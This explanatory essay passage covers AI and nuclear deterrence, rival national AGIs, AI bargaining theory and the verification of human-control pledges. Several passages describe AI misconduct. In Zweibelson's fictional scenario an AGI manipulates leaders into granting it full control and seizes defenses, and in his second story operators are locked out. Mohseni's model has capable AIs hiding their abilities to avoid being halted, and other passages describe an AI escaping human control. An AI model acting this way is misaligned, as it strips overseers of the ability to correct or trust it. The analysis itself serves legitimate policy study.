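A true singleton would have no rivals, but Zweibelson also uses the word for an AI that runs a single country, so there can be a "singleton arms race." The singleton paradox is that an AI capable enough to end war would also be too capable for its makers to predict or restrain. It might protect everyone, only the country that built it, or no one, and people might not be able to tell which. They could believe they still controlled their weapons after they had lost that control.

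Zweibelson argues that deterrence remained feasible in the nuclear arms race because people controlled the weapons and the rivals were rational. A human outlook on life, shared across ideological lines, also helped prevent nuclear war. An AI in charge of a country's defense might not share that outlook. Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China all close to building one. The first to succeed might persuade the others to give up their projects in exchange for protection, or it might start a nuclear war to eliminate them. Zweibelson shows only that the existing balance would lose its basis, not that machines could never deter each other.

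By 2026 Zweibelson was more definite, arguing that an AGI in Berkeley that noticed another about to emerge in Beijing would try to eliminate it "at all costs." This is hard to reconcile with the paradox, because if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, nobody can be sure that it will attack its rivals. One reason to expect hostility is that a rival uses resources that an AI could put toward almost any goal. But an AI with goals also has a reason to avoid a war that would destroy it.

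### Twelve hours in May 2030

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* opens with a short piece of fiction. The United States and China each have an AGI, which Zweibelson defines as an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant fields. Western policy forbids any AGI to harm a human being. The two countries enjoy great prosperity and prepare for war, and then events move quickly:

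| What happens | What fails |
|---|---|
| The American AGI develops defenses that disable any incoming weapon | **Mutual vulnerability.** China can't count on its missiles getting through |
| It tells American leaders that only an AGI in full control can stop a Chinese attack | **Informed participation.** The leaders rely on the AGI to tell them whether they need it |
| On May 27, it takes over all American defenses | **Human control.** China can no longer assume that fear for American lives will restrain its rival |
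| Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI rates the threat at nearly 100 percent and attacks worldwide | **Strategic stability.** Waiting looks as dangerous as war |
| The AGIs destroy each other and almost all advanced technology | **Deterrence.** Each could ruin the other, but this did not prevent the attack |
| Neither country is sure who won | **The ability to stop.** No person could have offered or accepted a ceasefire |

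Tan's nuclear formula helps to explain the Chinese AGI's decision. Let r be the chance that the other side will attack anyway. Even if victory brings no prize, striking first is better than waiting when the chance of disarming the opponent is above

1 − r + I/D

As before, let the damage from retaliation (D) be 1,000 and the cost of striking (I) be 1. The attacker needs a 90.1 percent chance of success if r is 10 percent, 50.1 percent if r is 50 percent, and only 1.1 percent if r is 99 percent. An AI that is nearly certain of being attacked will therefore strike even when it is very unlikely to succeed, even if it values its own survival and calculates perfectly.

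How to judge this scenario then depends on the threat estimate, and Zweibelson doesn't explain where it came from. If it was wrong, this was a false alarm with no one like Petrov to question it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, so twelve hours gave the presidents time to talk. If the estimate was right, a conversation might only have delayed the war.

The story is also only weak evidence that removing people caused the war, because a perfect missile shield would undermine MAD even if people ran both countries. Elsewhere in the article, Zweibelson suggests that a country about to lose the AGI race might launch a nuclear first strike while it still could, and people would make that decision.

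Zweibelson calls a war that people cannot perceive or comprehend "phantasmal." In the story, people see only the results, as nearly every advanced machine stops working and civilization returns to the seventeenth century overnight. That setback is probably exaggerated, because people would still have the books and knowledge they had before AGI. But billions of people depend on modern power and transport for food, and the rule against harming humans protects them from direct attack without protecting those systems.

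### Whether a machine would fear the destruction of people

Zweibelson calls AGI the first superweapon that could change its own purpose, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. That possibility is the strongest part of the case for human control. A deterrent threat has to endanger something the other side values. If an AI's aims change, a threat that deterred it for years may stop working, and the country making the threat may not notice.

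A threat to kill people can deter an AI only if the AI cares about them or needs them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, includes both possibilities in a model of bargaining. One parameter is the weight the AI gives to human welfare. Another is its independence, the share of its output it could maintain without human help. At 40 percent independence, an AI that cared nothing for people would still lose 60 percent of its output if they stopped working, so it would have a selfish reason to keep cities safe. At 100 percent, it would lose no output even if every city were destroyed.

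D in the nuclear formula would then be zero for an AI with no concern for people. At even odds of disarming the opponent, the prize needed to justify a first strike would fall from 1,002 to 2. Even thousands of rival missiles aimed at cities would not deter such an AI.

The argument doesn't quite establish that people must control the AI. If its makers could give an AI a lasting concern for its country's citizens, it would have the same reason to hold back as a president has, even without human involvement. A human dictator who cares nothing for the population is also hard to deter by threatening the population. MAD needs a decision-maker who will suffer from the threatened loss, and human control is the only method with a track record of providing one. People who take part in the decision can also question a threat estimate, which would be useful even if the AI cared about them deeply.

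A rival could instead threaten the AI's data centers. This might deter an AI that wanted to keep running, provided it had no copies hidden elsewhere.

Rendall and colleagues think such speculation has limits. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They think the real question is whether humans would remain in control at all.

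### How AIs might avoid a war

The optimistic reply is that sufficiently rational AIs would avoid war because it is wasteful. Suppose two AIs want resources worth 100, AI A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from war, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Any agreement that gives A between 40 and 80, and B the rest, is better for both.

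People can do this arithmetic too, and they still fight wars. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war. One is private information, which can leave both sides expecting to win. If the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting whether or not it won, and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, then each expects 60 from fighting, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

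Another explanation for war is that a rising power can't make a believable promise about how it will act once it is stronger. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If A's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 percent next year, its expected gain from war will fall from 40 to zero. B could promise to be generous next year, but nothing would hold it to the promise, so A has a reason to attack now.

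AIs might have ways around both problems that people lack. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves. If full disclosure were too dangerous, the copies could examine each other and report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. In a nuclear standoff, an AI might learn that its rival's submarines would survive an attack without learning where they were. To make a promise binding, two AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty (a "value handshake"). *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, provides a mathematical framework for such deals. If both sides can make conditional commitments and disclosures, there is always at least one equilibrium in which they avoid wasteful conflict.

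A treaty that neither side could break would improve on MAD, which works only while both sides remain vulnerable. But the researchers who have analyzed this case most carefully don't think such a treaty would be enough to ensure peace.

### Where the optimistic case is weak

An AI that inspects a copy of its rival has to confirm that the copy is genuine, because the rival could hand over a peaceful version and keep an aggressive one. Clifton accepts that it may be hard to verify whether the other side has revealed its real information, and that some systems may be too complex to inspect fully.

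Early AIs might also be able to start a war before they can inspect each other or design successors. Even if they could make themselves more transparent, doing so might take time and let a rival get ahead. Telling an opponent that an escalation was accidental requires no new technology, yet the models in Payne's simulated crises did not do it.

A greater ability to make credible commitments can also increase the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this ability "dual-use" because it can enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way to back out. Clifton warns that even a modest increase in credibility could encourage AIs to make more threats.

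The hardest problem, incompatible commitments, remains even if every promise is believable. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that have no private information and whose commitments are fully credible. Before they bargain, each can limit what it will later accept. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 percent of a resource and Bob to demanding 70 percent, they can't agree. Each then does whatever it has committed to doing if talks fail, which could mean war.

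They can end up in this position because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. Alice might even close the channel through which she learns about Bob's commitments, to show that he can't influence her by committing first, and Bob might do the same. In a nuclear crisis, the equivalent would be both leaders cutting the hotline to prove they were serious.

Conditional commitments could help. Alice and Bob might agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will try another bargaining procedure before fighting, and another after that. Clifton also discusses "surrogate goals," which would make an AI respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat to what its overseers value. If bargaining failed and the rival carried out its threat, it would simulate some clouds and nobody would die. Deterrence would no longer depend on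 threats to cities. But the rival would have to believe that the AI would respond to the substitute threat as strongly as to a real one, and a rival with missiles already aimed at the cities might see no reason to switch.

The case for peace also assumes that the AIs themselves would lose from war. Clifton thinks it is unlikely that an AI would be purely spiteful, but a little spite would make the losses easier to accept. Training could produce spite if developers reward a system for finishing ahead of its opponents, because the system then has a reason to accept a loss whenever its opponent loses more. A military AI that learned strategy by winning war games could develop this preference, and might then accept its own side's ruin if the enemy's was worse.

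*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects more generally that intelligence doesn't automatically bring skill at bargaining. This makes the ending of Zweibelson's story less absurd. Two machines far cleverer than any diplomat could still fail to make a deal, especially if one was rapidly becoming stronger and couldn't promise to leave the other alone.

### Deterrence between people and an AI

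The standoff might also be between an AI and humanity. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) suggests that a superintelligence that escaped human control might acquire the ability to destroy humankind, as its equivalent of MAD. People could threaten to cut off its power or destroy its data centers.

One proposal would make the human side of this threat automatic. People would delay handing critical infrastructure to AI, keep control of the chip supply, and design data centers that can't run without human labor. An AI that killed everyone would then shut down too. No one would have to survive an attack or decide to retaliate, so the AI would have no reason to doubt the threat. This would solve the problem that Perimeter was built for, and a false alarm couldn't set it off.

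An AI's dependence on people protects fewer of them than it seems to. An AI that needed 10,000 technicians could kill everyone else, or force the technicians to work. Mohseni finds that dependence gives bargaining power only to people whom the AI can't replace. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would if talks failed. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls the essential input stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The rest of the population has to rely on the AI's concern for them much earlier.

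Robots could end the dependence on people. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

In the model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. One is the share of its output that it would lose without their help. The other is the damage they could do in a conflict, as a share of what the AI could produce at full capacity. They can stay better off than before AI only if the two add up to more than the share of resources they need to live that well. If that share is 20 percent, and keeping people able to work takes no more than that, the results are:

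| Output lost without human help | Damage people could do | Total leverage | Can people stay better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | Possibly |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | No |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | Possibly |
| 0% | 15% | 15% | No |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | Possibly |

The last row is the closest to MAD. The AI would be better off without people and leaves them enough only because they could hurt it. Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy a fixed amount of output equal to 30 percent of what the AI can produce today, that amount will be only 3 percent once the AI can produce ten times as much. But if people could shut down every data center, the AI would lose everything however productive it became. Whether people keep their leverage therefore depends on whether they can shut down every copy of the AI.

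People who expect to lose their leverage over an AI have a reason to stop it while they can, and the AI has a reason to appear weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that, under some assumptions, every highly capable AI would hide its abilities if people would otherwise halt it, even one that cared about people. People might then keep trusting a deterrent that had already stopped working. Mohseni recommends finding ways to bind AIs to future terms before that happens, and warns against a rule that halts an AI based on its capability alone.

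A standoff may not be necessary. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably want the same land, energy and materials that people do.

### A stable standoff that people would reject

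A standoff is stable if neither side attacks, but the people living under it will also want to live decently and be able to change the arrangement. Nuclear MAD already holds whole populations hostage, but their governments can negotiate arms reductions. If two AIs had permanently bound themselves to carry out their threats, no government could release them from that commitment.

Peace between AIs could also be bad for people. In Mohseni's model, bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if bargaining failed. The more harm an AI could do to them in a conflict, the less it needs to offer for their cooperation. An agreement can be peaceful and efficient and still leave them worse off than if AI had never existed. Two national AIs might divide the world's resources between them without ever fighting, and leave people very little. In one of Zweibelson's possible futures, there is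 no war, but humanity lives in a kind of zoo with bars it can't perceive and has no say in anything that matters.

Loyal AIs can also fail to keep the peace. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems with their developers' aims does not sufficiently reduce the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them. An American AI and a Chinese AI could each serve its country faithfully and still lock in incompatible demands. The article adds that people can't safely leave this problem to the AIs, and that developers are better placed to coordinate, for example by building separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid damaging conflict. Rival countries would have to agree on this before they handed over their defenses to AIs.

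They would also need to be sure they could take back control. Zweibelson's 2026 article closes with a second story, in which the United States and its NATO allies deploy a worldwide AI defense system. The leaders of 27 countries promise that only people will have authority over its major decisions. A week later, the system's operators are locked out.

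## Promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions, and how they could be checked

Real governments have made promises about nuclear weapons much like the one in Zweibelson's second story. Other countries have no reliable way to check any of these promises.

### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, calls this consensus encouraging but nonbinding. The leaders' statement covers the decision but not the warnings and reports that would inform it.

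France, Britain and the United States made a broader pledge earlier, in 2022, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Their paper doesn't mention AI, but "informing" could include early warning.

A draft of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI contained much the same promise, but Shanahan points out that the final text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A year after the final text came out, Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions.

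| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **France, Britain and the US, 2022** | Human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Any mention of AI |
| **US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version** | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials review some autonomous weapons | A person's approval of each attack; unarmed systems, such as warning software |
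| **Political Declaration, final 2023 text** | Responsible use of military AI in general | Nuclear weapons |
| **Biden and Xi, 2024** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, intelligence and planning |
| **Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025** | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision | The advice a president receives before deciding |

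The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review that Directive 3000.09 requires when there is an urgent military need, and a war would create many such needs. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, and Congress can change it.

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined none of the nuclear pledges in the table, but that doesn't show that any of them wants a machine to launch its missiles. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. The head of US Strategic Command had told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate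 decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people. Shanahan and Kimball may differ mainly over what counts as direct use, since software that summarizes warnings for a general, for example, could be classified either way.

### The Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

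China seems more interested in broad principles for AI than in nuclear limits. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved," according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war, but it is easier to satisfy because one officer pressing a button would count as human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted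 that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit in Shenzhen. In the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments. Even so, China's agreement to any three-way nuclear dialogue was a modest change.

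At a UN conference on December 4, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Why "a human in the loop" is hard to verify

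Arms inspectors have usually measured physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz), but no instrument can show who is in charge of a decision.

Software makes these promises harder to check because the host country could install a different version of a launch program hours after an inspector had read every line of it. Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint to prove that a program hasn't changed, but only on the machines that the host chooses to show them.

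Nuclear-armed states also have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. To rule out a hidden automatic trigger, inspectors would have to search all of these systems and networks, and they would learn a great deal about how to disable American retaliation.

Even full access would not show whether a human was really judging the machine's recommendations. If those recommendations were right 99 percent of the time, the records of an officer who approved everything and an officer who caught every mistake would differ in only 1 case out of 100.

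Planting false alarms in exercises would be a better test. If an attentive officer has an 80 percent chance of rejecting each planted alarm, that officer should reject about 16 out of 20, while an officer who approves everything would reject none. But officers who knew foreigners were watching would be unusually careful, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of a real attack.

Governments would first have to agree on what to check. Kimball notes that "a human in the loop" has no agreed definition, and that nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. A useful definition would have to require that the human have enough time, a second source of evidence and the power to refuse.

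### Warning systems and conventional forces

A president can make the final decision alone and still act on a machine's mistake, much as American officers nearly did with the Chinese ship. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule would help the president, but a foreign government couldn't check whether analysts followed it.

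Klare and Liang warn that an early-warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn signs of attack that mean little in practice. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. A rival might also corrupt the training data, become too confident that this had worked, and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

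Conventional forces matter because they share bases, sensors and communications with nuclear forces. Suppose AI software helps plan a limited attack on an enemy's air defenses, and its target list includes a command post that also serves the enemy's missiles. The enemy could mistake the attack for an attempt to disarm it. If the weapons are also partly autonomous, the planners and the operators may each assume that someone else has checked for this danger. Kimball cites an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear-related infrastructure in their 2025 war as an example of strikes that could provoke nuclear retaliation, although Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

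Reconnaissance drones could cause similar confusion. During a crisis, a drone that malfunctioned and hit a mobile missile launcher might look like the first shot of a larger attack. People would still make the final decisions, so both countries could keep the Biden–Xi pledge throughout such a crisis and end up in a nuclear war anyway.

### Hotlines, incident agreements and firebreaks

A hotline would let a government explain that its drone had malfunctioned. An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems could also set rules for how close drones may come to another country's forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warships and aircraft in 1972. The new US–China channel for AI incidents might lead to such an agreement.

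Distance rules have the advantage that the other side can check them with radar. But radar can't show why a drone broke the rules, and a government would call it a malfunction even if it had sent the drone deliberately. A hotline helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense.

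Klare and Liang propose a binding rule requiring autonomous weapons to shut down if they lose radio contact with their operators. A country could demonstrate this feature to others. But an enemy could disable a whole fleet by jamming its radios, so the owner would have a strong reason to remove the feature once a war began.

They also recommend keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorize a launch. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, which would create a "firebreak." A physical gap between two networks is easier to inspect than software, provided the country allows inspections. But the person carrying the information might just copy the warning system's output, and engineers could connect the networks after the inspectors left.

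### Guarantees built into AI chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It could prove to outsiders what a chip had been used for and block uses that broke agreed rules. The device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

Countries would need to trust the processor. China might reject an American design because of long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design one together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors gave different results.

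They also want inspectors to monitor the factories and thoroughly test a random sample of devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slips n compromised devices past the other checks, and inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, the results are:

| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
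|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This is encouraging for agreements on the largest AI projects, which need huge numbers of chips. It is much less useful for nuclear command, because an automated launch system might need only ten. Inspectors would have to test about 26 percent of all devices to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those ten. A government could also use older chips without a guarantee processor, and Perimeter needed no AI chips.

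Another problem with the locking feature is that the device shuts down when two processors disagree, so a fault or a cyberattack on one processor could trigger it. A data center would lose some computing time, but in a nuclear command system the shutdown could block an order to retaliate, a risk few governments would accept.

### Showing restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, that the United States would not use a large lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to attack early or to automate its nuclear forces.

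They identify two obstacles. A penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise may not last.

A government can't solve these problems just by spending money to show good faith. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a peaceful government and 150 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive government would then match any sum the peaceful one was willing to spend. Instead, a government has to accept a penalty that it would suffer only if it broke its word.

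| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Public promises and regular diplomacy** | What leaders currently intend | Promises are cheap, and voters may not punish a leader for breaking one made to an adversary |
| **Appointing officials with a record of restraint** | The preferences of the people in charge | They may be replaced or change their minds |
| **Training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty** | How developers want the models to behave | Training is unreliable, and the owner can retrain a model |
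| **Limits on AI chips' capabilities** | That a known AI lacks certain dangerous abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research AI could still help to design weapons |
| **Stronger congressional control over war and secret weapons programs** | That a president would face opposition | A fast attack by machines might fall outside the legal definition of war |
| **Valuable assets held by a third party** | That breaking the promise would be expensive | The assets may be worth too little, or the United States might seize them |
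| **Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack** | That these particular weapons can't start a war | They would have to recognize aggression reliably, and other weapons might not have the same limits |
| **Automatic destruction of key American assets after an American first strike** | That a first strike would be costly even if the victim couldn't retaliate | A false alarm could destroy the assets for no reason |

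The legal definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might meet neither condition.

Patell and Guest think that having a third party hold a country's assets is one of the more promising options. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But American leaders would have to put a vital resource where they couldn't protect it, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today.

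They don't expect any single measure to be enough. Combining several might work because a rival would probably be uncertain about the danger. Suppose a rival puts the chance that AI could let one country dominate at 30 percent, the chance that the United States would get there first at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then use its power to destroy the rival's independence at 40 percent. If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the rival would put the overall danger at 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 percent. Measures that halved the 40 percent estimate would reduce the overall danger to 3 percent. That could persuade a government close to attacking to wait, though one that considered any such risk intolerable might still attack. New restrictions on secret AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were on the way.

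### Who would gain by breaking a pledge

A country is most likely to keep a promise of human control if automation would do little for its security. In an invented example, Country A has well-protected submarines and several ways to contact them. It expects to be able to retaliate after 95 percent of possible attacks if people are in charge, and after 98 percent if the system is automated. Country B has a small arsenal and one vulnerable command center, so its figures are 40 and 85 percent. Automation adds only 3 percentage points for A, which gives it little reason to accept even a small risk of an accidental launch. B gains 45 points and might accept a large risk.

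A country that automates to make its threats more credible has to break its pledge openly, but one that automates to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, can do so in secret. Inspectors would be least likely to find that second kind of violation.

The United States therefore gives up less than a country such as Pakistan or North Korea would by making the same promise. It may also weaken other countries' promises by getting better at finding their missiles. Klare and Liang expect that if one country showed it could hunt down mobile launchers, a rival that relied on those launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. The rival's leaders would still make the decision, but they might have only minutes to judge whether the warning was real.

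Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and agreeing that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Both steps would give people more time to decide, but a government can safely wait only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. Limits on drones near missile bases or submarine patrol areas could therefore do more for human control than another declaration. The dialogue the three presidents promised in Shenzhen could cover such limits. The United States would then have to bargain over its ability to find Russian and Chinese missiles, an advantage it has worked on for decades.
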